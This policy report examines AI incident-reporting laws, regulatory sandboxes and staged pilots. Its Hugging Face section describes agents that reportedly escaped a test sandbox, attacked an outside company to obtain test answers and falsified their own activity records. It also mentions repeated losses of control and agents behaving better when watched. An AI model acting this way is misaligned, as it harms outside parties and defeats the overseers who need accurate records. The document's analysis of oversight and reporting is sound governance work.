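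| New York and Illinois laws | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | OpenAI's report on Hugging Face |
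| Frontier Model Forum agreement (voluntary) | Flaws in safety or security, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities | None known | Other member companies | Not public |

The Californian definition comes from a California State Assembly analysis and the European one from DLA Piper (2025). Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also have fixed reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

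Outsiders can't tell how well the Californian law is working, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records requests and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition. The chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

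The private agreement is just as hard to judge. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete with one another but face many of the same attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies had implemented the agreement or how much they used it.

Most of what the public knows about these incidents has come from voluntary disclosures and journalists. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini hacks, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had previously disclosed. Anthropic was more forthcoming, and itself told the government that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it should have been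 using a practice form. The White House then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, although no federal law clearly requires them to, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began inside OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face on July 11, apparently to get the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part.

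Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16 it announced that an AI agent had apparently attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was. On July 21 OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. It also told law enforcement and the EU's AI Office. Other AI executives publicly asked for details, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The report has since come out.

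So for ten days, the victim couldn't tell other companies which developer's models to guard against. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. This would let a victim contact the developer directly, perhaps within hours.

OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. They learned a good deal about how the agents had behaved, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or it had responded. Their report is useful to engineers at other companies, but it can't show whether OpenAI ignored a warning.

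### Did any rule require a report?

A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the level the law defines as a catastrophe.

The closest fit is the deception clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The METR investigation found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the clause excludes only tests designed to bring out this sort of deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The state could therefore have argued that the clause applied, although it would have had difficulty showing a greater risk of catastrophe.

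Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta argue that it may fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no serious damage to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that OpenAI did have to report it but that future incidents might not qualify. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. The Code, which OpenAI signed, also supports this broader reading, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

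A separate dispute is whether the act applies to models that no customer can use yet. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing of such models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the act may apply even to models a company never releases. If Andrš is wrong, a developer could have a serious accident with its most capable system and not have to report it to EU regulators because the system wasn't on sale.

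### What followed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes incident reporting and outside audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI paused some training, and its leaders called for a stronger SB 53.

In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its examination of the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been poor, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It pointed to incident reporting in aviation and medicine as a model, though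 it warned that such practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. This is somewhat unfair, because the panel did mention the security lapses, but it identifies a real gap. The investigators with the best access had agreed not to judge the company. A good incident report has to cover both what the model did and what managers did when they saw signs of trouble.

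California's attorney general is now trying to establish the second part in court. The state sued OpenAI on November 16 under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

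According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state seems to have learned the number only because it was already investigating. Now that the number is in a lawsuit, other companies' lawyers will probably advise them not to disclose such counts, or not to keep them.

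The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. The European Commission has since asked both OpenAI and Anthropic, which has disclosed similar incidents, how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission knows less about developers that, unlike these two, have disclosed nothing.

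### Incidents the laws would miss

The next table applies the rules to several kinds of event. Only the California entry on Hugging Face comes from an official. The other entries are interpretations of the definitions, which no court has tested.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Disputed | Control incident |
| A model files visa applications on a live government site | No | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
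| An agent escapes a test environment but reaches no outsider | Probably not | Probably not | Control incident |
| A safeguard stops an agent that is trying to escape | No | No | Probably a near miss |
| A criminal tricks a released model into hacking a company | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Only if the harm is serious enough | Not a control incident |

The state laws would require developers to report a disaster but not most of the warning signs before it. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California, but this doesn't close the gap because they define incidents in nearly the same way. Under SB 53, developers also send the state confidential summaries of in-house risks. These might mention recurring problems, but they assess catastrophic risk in general and needn't describe each event.

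Near misses are the most important incidents to report. The irregular activity in May came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, much as another crew nearly hit a mountain six weeks before the TWA crash. If OpenAI had been required to report that activity, officials could have asked whether the tests were safe to continue, and other companies could have checked their own test environments. But a strange log entry is less alarming than a near crash, so they might still have missed its importance.

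GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its proposal would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to collect reports of every cyberattack involving an AI company. That position is reasonable for stolen passwords and other ordinary attacks on a company, but less persuasive when the company's own AI is the attacker. The federal definition already separates these two kinds of attack.

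The number of reports could become a problem as companies run more agents. If five developers each had 80 losses of control a year, they would file 400 reports, fewer than the aviation system receives in a working day, but near misses would add many more. Companies could send minor near misses in batches, using a common form, and report an escape from a test environment immediately.

Protection for companies is harder to get right. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, but broad protection would let a reckless company escape a lawsuit by reporting the problem first. Narrower protection could follow the aviation waiver. A regulator would not fine a company for an accidental near miss that it reported promptly, but victims of actual harm could still sue, using evidence from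 outside the report. The protection would not cover a company that had ignored an earlier warning of the same problem.

The aviation rule requiring five years without a violation would need changing. A company that runs millions of agents will have repeated incidents even if it is careful, so it would soon lose its protection and its reason to report. A better rule would continue the protection as long as an outside investigator confirmed that the company had fixed the causes of earlier incidents. IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the regulator could withhold it without winning a court case.

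## Testing products under supervision in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited arrangement in which chosen firms test a product, often with some rules relaxed or clarified. Officials can watch the product while only a few people are using it, whereas they usually get an incident report after something has gone wrong. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment, which is the kind OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

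Regulators were supervising trials of new products before the term "regulatory sandbox" existed. In 2004 the Philippine central bank had no rules for mobile money, so it let two telephone companies test it under close supervision. Five years later the bank published guidelines on electronic money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first official regulatory sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own, often for financial technology.

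### From application to exit

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe how the FCA's sandbox works. A typical test goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** A firm describes its product, how it will test it and how it will protect customers.
2. **Selection.** The FCA looks for genuine innovations that would benefit British consumers, from firms that need its help. It accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied for the first five rounds.
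3. **Test plan.** A case officer helps the firm design the test and get the authorisation it needs. In the EU's AI sandboxes, the firm and the regulator agree on a written plan that sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable.
4. **Relaxing or clarifying rules.** Depending on the scheme, the regulator suspends a rule during the test, promises not to fine the firm, or explains how the rule applies to the product.
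5. **Testing.** The firm offers the product to a limited number of customers, for six months in the FCA's case, and reports regularly. It needs a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong, because the FCA doesn't insure them.
6. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation.

In the EU's version, the regulator writes the exit report, and the bodies that check whether AI products comply with the law must count it in the firm's favour. The report doesn't guarantee that the product will pass. The regulator can also suspend or end a test. It could end the test of a recruitment tool, for example, if the tool kept ranking women below equally qualified men and the developer couldn't fix it.

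### Waiving a rule or explaining it

Some sandboxes temporarily exempt firms from certain rules, while others only give advice. The French data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because EU law doesn't allow it to exempt anyone from data protection rules. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, similarly describes the AI Act's sandboxes as a place to work through new and complex legal questions before a product goes on sale.

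The AI Act falls between the two. A firm in one of its sandboxes must still pay for any damage it does to others, but regulators can't fine it if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. This protection does little for firms because most of the act's duties begin when a product goes on the market or into use, and sandbox tests take place before that, when there is little to fine a firm for. The main benefit is finding out what the regulator will expect later.

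A regulator that advises firms in a sandbox can learn where they misunderstand a rule, but it has to waive the rule to learn what happens without it. A waiver also exposes customers to more risk, and a good result can easily mislead the regulator, because a short test with few customers will probably miss the rare accidents that many safety rules exist to prevent.

### What the British sandbox achieved

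Cornelli and colleagues studied whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. Firms entered in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers compared 56 firms before and after entry with those that had yet to enter. Comparing firms in the sandbox with all others could have overstated its effect, because the FCA had picked promising firms.

Firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, over the two years after they entered the sandbox. The chance that a firm would raise any money in a given quarter rose by about half, or 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%. A matched comparison of 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered also showed an increase of about 15% in capital raised.

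These results don't fit together well. If firms raise money 50% more often and the deals are no smaller, the total should rise by about 50%. The likely explanation is that the main calculation uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, which doesn't give reliable percentages when firms raise nothing in most quarters, as they do here. The researchers tried other ways of handling the zeros and still found an increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

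Firms may also have applied when their products were nearly ready, in which case they would have raised more money anyway. But the increase was largest for small, young firms, and much of the extra money came from foreign and first-time investors, who know the least about a firm. This suggests the FCA's supervision reassured investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, so the free legal advice probably mattered too.

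The study didn't examine whether customers lost money or whether the products got safer, and it says it was too early to judge the effect on consumers. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business in early 2022, compared with 60% of the matched firms, but a firm can survive while treating its customers badly. If investors see a place in the sandbox as a seal of approval, customers may too, although the regulator has only watched a short test.

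### Europe's AI sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments, moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires transparent and fair selection criteria and an answer to applicants within three months. Draft rules from late 2025 would make the sandboxes free for small firms and let regulators recover their costs from larger ones.

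Spain was the first EU member state to open a regulatory sandbox for AI. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports that it began in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and that the experience helped the Spanish regulator publish guidelines on complying with the EU AI Act in December 2025. In August 2025, no other member state had a sandbox running, and 16 had not announced any plans. Marcelin warns that companies might choose the country with the least strict sandbox. Common EU rules for sandboxes would reduce this risk, but countries with little money or few specialists would still supervise less closely.

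The sandboxes are also supposed to help improve the act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that reports on the sandboxes must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the law. This requirement is unusual, and it is useful because it gives someone the job of collecting evidence for the next revision, although nobody has to adopt the recommendations.

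The July amendments also let the Commission's AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox. It would admit AI systems that the office supervises, mostly products built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. OpenAI or Google could be eligible, but small and medium-sized firms would have priority.

On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed a non-binding Council Recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of every kind. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, the Commission says the principles are for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, so they would probably change little for AI Act sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

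### Utah, Texas, Britain and Singapore

American states have been more willing to waive rules. Utah opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020 and one for all industries in 2021, and since 2024 a state AI office has been able to relax particular rules for AI products by agreement. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This should catch common mistakes, but a system that made a serious error in 1% of renewals would still have about an 8% chance of making none in the first 250.

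The Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need. They report to the state every quarter, and officials can't punish them for breaking rules the state has waived. The state can't waive the law's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

In October 2025 the British government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", which would temporarily relax particular regulations for AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport. Unlike the FCA's sandbox, it would apply to the whole economy. Some protections, including workers' rights, would stay in place during tests. The government asked the public whether ministers or individual regulators should run the lab.

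Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, pairs organisations that use AI with specialist firms that test their products, for example by checking whether a chatbot leaks private data. An earlier pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. The sandbox doesn't waive any rules, so governments can't use it to learn which rules to drop, but it probably produces more evidence about how AI products fail than a sandbox that mostly gives legal advice.

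### Who gets in

Bhargavi Ganesh, Jose Guridi and Thiago Moraes used official documents to compare 16 AI-relevant sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions. All 16 aim to help regulators learn, and 13 consider benefits to society when choosing participants, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026). But businesses were the largest group admitted to every sandbox that published its admissions, including those open to other organisations. No sandbox explicitly accepts individuals or informal groups.

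Who can join a sandbox matters more now that AI lets one person build software that used to take a company. If regulators mostly see firms that can afford lawyers and compliance staff, they won't learn how products work when the people behind them have neither. But individuals are harder to supervise and may have no money to compensate anyone they harm. Ganesh, Guridi and Moraes suggest judging the project instead of the type of organisation, and helping participants learn to manage risks during the test.

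### The dispute over the SANDBOX Act

In the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, proposed a federal sandbox that could waive almost any federal agency's rules for AI products. It would work like this:

1. A company asks the White House science office to waive or modify particular rules, and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks.
2. The office sends the request to the agencies responsible for those rules. Each has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If an agency misses the deadline, the office may assume that it doesn't object.
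3. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director of the science office, who can grant the waiver anyway.
4. The company signs an agreement on how it will reduce the risks. It must warn customers that they are using a test product and report harmful incidents within 72 hours.
5. The waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times.
6. Every year the director sends Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress then considers on a fast timetable.

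The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. Cruz said it would give entrepreneurs room to build within "a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* (2025). The chip designer Arm said in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* that a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. Supporters also argue that the tests would help legislators keep rules up to date.

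The liberal Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group quoted in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, fears that the White House would do favours for large technology companies. A similar argument broke out in August 2026 over "AI Innovation Labs" for financial services in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that 78 civil rights, worker and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove the labs from the bill. The groups don't object to companies trying out AI, but want the usual protections to apply during the trials.

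Supporters of the SANDBOX Act have some good arguments. Under the bill, customers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages, the director would have to report every waiver to Congress, and companies would have to disclose any unexpected risks they found. Currently, a company whose useful product breaks an outdated rule has to wait for an agency to rewrite the rule, which can take years.

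But the critics are right that the bill would create much more than a testing scheme. With four renewals, a "temporary" waiver could last ten years, and the bill sets no maximum number of customers. The director can also apply for waivers and then overrule an agency that refuses them. The yearly list for Congress may include rules the director wants to repeal "for any reason", so a rule could be listed without any test. Most of the evidence would come from the companies, and the bill doesn't require a comparison group or an outside evaluator. The FCA's supervisors regulate the industry whose products they test, while this bill would let a political office overrule the specialists. Congress could keep most of the benefits by requiring the agency's consent, limiting the number of customers and paying for independent evaluations.

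### A hospital triage tool

A sandbox keeps risk small only if harm stays within the test, somebody can reverse it, and the regulator can see what is happening. A payments app with 500 customers meets these conditions fairly well because it can lose only those customers' money, the firm can pay them back, and every transaction leaves a record.

An AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a harder case, but a sandbox could still suit it. Harm would mostly be confined to patients at the participating hospitals. A hospital can switch the tool off and return to its old procedure the same day, but this can't undo a death that a wrong rating has already caused. The hospital should therefore first run the tool while nurses make decisions without seeing its ratings, then show nurses the ratings and let them overrule the tool. The regulator can compare the ratings with what doctors later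 found.

A test like this can also produce enough data to detect a rise in errors. Suppose nurses working alone underrate the urgency of 5% of urgent patients, and nurses using the tool do so for 8%. The test would need about 1,060 urgent patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 200 patients arrive each day and one in ten is urgent, recruiting them would take about three and a half months. A fault that affected one patient in 100,000 would probably not show up in the test, so the hospital would need to keep checking afterward.

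### A general-purpose agent

An AI agent that can use the internet for almost any task is much less suitable for a sandbox, because limiting it to 500 customers doesn't limit how many people it can affect. Hugging Face wasn't taking part in OpenAI's test, and it had no chance to agree to the risk or prepare for it.

The damage may also be permanent. A developer that shuts down an agent still can't retrieve stolen data from everyone who has copied it, or be sure of finding all the malicious code the agent has added to other people's software. If the developer publishes the model's weights during the test, nobody can end the test.

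Supervision is difficult too, because an agent may falsify its records, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, or behave better when it recognises a test. Cutting off its internet access would help contain it but make the test much less realistic.

The SANDBOX Act would handle such an agent badly. If a company breaks its agreement, the director must give it at least 30 days to fix the problem before revoking the waiver, which is far too long if an agent is attacking other people's computers. The duty to report incidents mostly concerns harm to consumers, so it might not cover a break-in at another company. A waiver would also give a frontier developer less than it might expect, because it applies to federal agencies' rules, and the American laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws.

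Sandboxes are more promising for products that use a frontier model to do one limited job. Suppose a town uses an agent to read building permit applications and draft decisions, and an official signs each one. The agent has no internet access beyond what this work requires, and a separate system that it can't alter keeps the records. A mistake would mostly affect applicants and their neighbours, and the town could usually correct it before anyone started building. The regulator could check a sample of decisions against the planning rules. The EU-wide sandbox could accept a product like this if the model's own developer had built it.

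The result of a sandbox test would apply only to the model and job tested. At the current pace, AI time horizons would roughly triple during a six-month test, so the company will want to switch to a newer model before it ends. The test plan should specify which changes are small enough to allow and which require starting again. Replacing the model or giving the agent a web browser should require a new test.

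## Granting permission in stages through regulatory pilots

In a regulatory pilot, a regulator applies a new rule or permission on a limited scale to learn whether to extend it. Sandboxes also involve a few chosen firms and close supervision, but they mainly test a firm's product rather than the regulator's rule. A pilot should end with a decision to extend the rule, change it or drop it.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether it can let companies update an approved AI product without asking permission each time. Before the pilot starts, it should settle:

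- a question that the results can answer, such as whether updates made without prior approval cause more serious errors
- a comparison, for instance by choosing at random which updates still go through the old procedure
- the data each company must report, in a common format
- a stopping rule, such as ending the pilot early after three serious errors in a month
- an end date, when the permission lapses unless the regulator renews it

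A regulatory pilot needs a comparison so that the regulator can tell whether the new rule caused any errors that occur. It also needs an end date, because otherwise companies build businesses on the temporary permission, which makes it hard to withdraw.

### Certifying the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began Pre-Cert, a pilot for regulating medical software. The FDA reviews medical devices under a framework from 1976, which suits a hip implant better than an app updated every few weeks. Under Pre-Cert, the agency would first appraise the company, including how it tested software and handled complaints. A company that did well would get a shorter review for each product and keep sending the FDA data after launch. RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health* lists the nine companies the agency chose, including Apple, Samsung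 and Roche.

In the pilot, FDA staff first went back over applications they had already decided. For some new products, they then carried out the normal review and compared it with a "mock" application based on the company's appraisal. The mock applications did not affect the real decisions, so patients faced no extra risk.

Existing law caused most of the pilot's problems, according to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022). An agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect identical information from ten or more companies, so the FDA included only nine. It also limited the pilot to products in its De Novo process, which is for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, and few products qualified. Medtech Insight's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece, says the FDA set the De Novo limit after three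 senators complained in 2018 that the agency was exceeding its powers.

A De Novo decision also sets conditions for later devices of the same kind, whoever makes them, so the FDA couldn't confine the experiment to the nine companies. It couldn't require those companies to provide more data than the law already did. They volunteered a lot of data, but in forms that were hard to compare.

The FDA caused one problem itself by beginning the appraisals without fixed criteria. It wanted to keep its options open, but the results were too vague to support decisions.

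In September 2022 the FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. The pilot had taken five years, but it showed that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. If the same is true of frontier AI, a regulator that approved a developer's safety framework would still have to test the developer's models.

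A legislature that wants useful pilots should let the agency demand data and limit a trial's legal effects to the participants. The cap of nine companies would matter less for frontier AI, because it has so few developers.

### Approving future changes in advance

Congress dealt with a narrower part of the problem in December 2022. The maker of an AI device normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. Under the new law, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

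1. A description of the changes the maker expects to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set beforehand.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, keeps this structure. So far, most makers don't use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024.

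One of the first published examples is Fibresolve, which looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, both at finding patients with the disease and at clearing those without it. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the update passed because the plan only required evidence that it wasn't much worse.

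The maker ran this study itself, on the same patients it had used to get the first version authorised. If it tests every update on them, it may choose changes that happen to suit those 300 people. The 10-point margin is also generous. If each update only had to come within 10 points of the version before it, two updates could reduce the share of sick patients found from 41% to 21%. Fibresolve's plan prevents this by also requiring every version to meet the original minimum standards, including finding more than 30% of sick patients.

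### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, calls its AI Airlock a sandbox, but the scheme is partly a pilot because the MHRA uses it to test how well its device rules work for AI. The first round began in April 2024, and the MHRA chose seven of 51 applicants for the second, which ended in March 2026.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) includes an example of a rule that is hard to apply. British rules depend heavily on a device's intended purpose, which the maker states. TORTUS, a tool that listens to medical consultations and writes up notes, was supposed only to document them. Without active safeguards, about 39% of its real-world notes contained something outside that purpose. With safeguards, 20% still did. One safeguard, meant to stop users from manipulating the tool, did well in simulated tests but made no significant difference in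 real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

The Airlock also examined change plans. The plan for an NHS tool that summarises hospital records covered new prompts and even a new underlying language model, and included tests that would block a change if it made the summaries worse. The size of a technical change turned out to be a poor guide to its importance. If a hospital stops having a clinician confirm a skin cancer tool's results, for example, the risk may rise a great deal even though the model hasn't changed.

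This is useful evidence, but the Airlock is a weak pilot. Four of the seven products took part only in simulation workshops, and the round didn't have to end with a decision on any particular rule. An outside evaluation found that participants liked the scheme and mostly wanted clearer guidance from it, but this doesn't show whether the scheme made patients safer.

Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* describes a draft that would introduce change plans for medical software. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects the amendment to take effect in June 2027. The draft appeared while the MHRA was still writing up the Airlock's second round, so it is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed.

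### Driverless cars in California

California has allowed driverless testing and deployment since April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A company moves through a series of permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), testing first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars to the public. Under rules approved in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

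These permits have no end date, so the scheme isn't strictly a pilot, but each stage works like one. Companies have long had to report collisions to the DMV within ten days, and those still testing have also had to report how often the automated system disengaged. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a broad update to the rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that companies must now report more data and the DMV can demand information about risky driving. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours.

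Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permission in 2023. On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired later found that its staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

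Regulators who grant permission in stages depend on the company for much of their evidence, so the consequences of hiding a failure have to be worse than those of the failure itself. Losing its permits, for example, harmed Cruise far more than any fine it paid.

In November 2026 the DMV imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, barring it from California's freeways from November 11. The ban covers both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). On November 5 three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier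 corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway driving everywhere else (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

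The DMV acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and withdrew only the part of the permission that was causing problems. It was slower to tell the public, who learned of the ban on November 17. "Imminent hazard" is a vague stopping rule. A company could plan better if its permit specified, for example, how many times its cars could enter a construction zone before losing freeway access.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company's own analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's published method compares its crash rate per mile with a human rate that researchers calculate from crash records for the same areas. They adjust it for where the cars drive and for injury crashes not reported to the police. The company chose the method, but outsiders can check much of it because American regulators publish the crash reports.

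The freeway bar is consistent with this record, because an average over many kinds of road can be excellent even if the cars handle one rare situation badly.

### What a clean record can prove

Regulators often widen a permission after a stage passes without a serious event. How much they can learn from this depends on the number of uses. If each use independently has a chance p of causing a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

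(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Uses without a serious event | Upper bound on the rate | Serious events this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

After 1,000 clean uses, a regulator can be fairly confident that the product fails less than once in 100 uses, which may be enough to allow a few thousand more. After a million, it can rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. By the same formula, California's 50,000 test miles without a serious crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, which is not much more than an American typically drives in a year.

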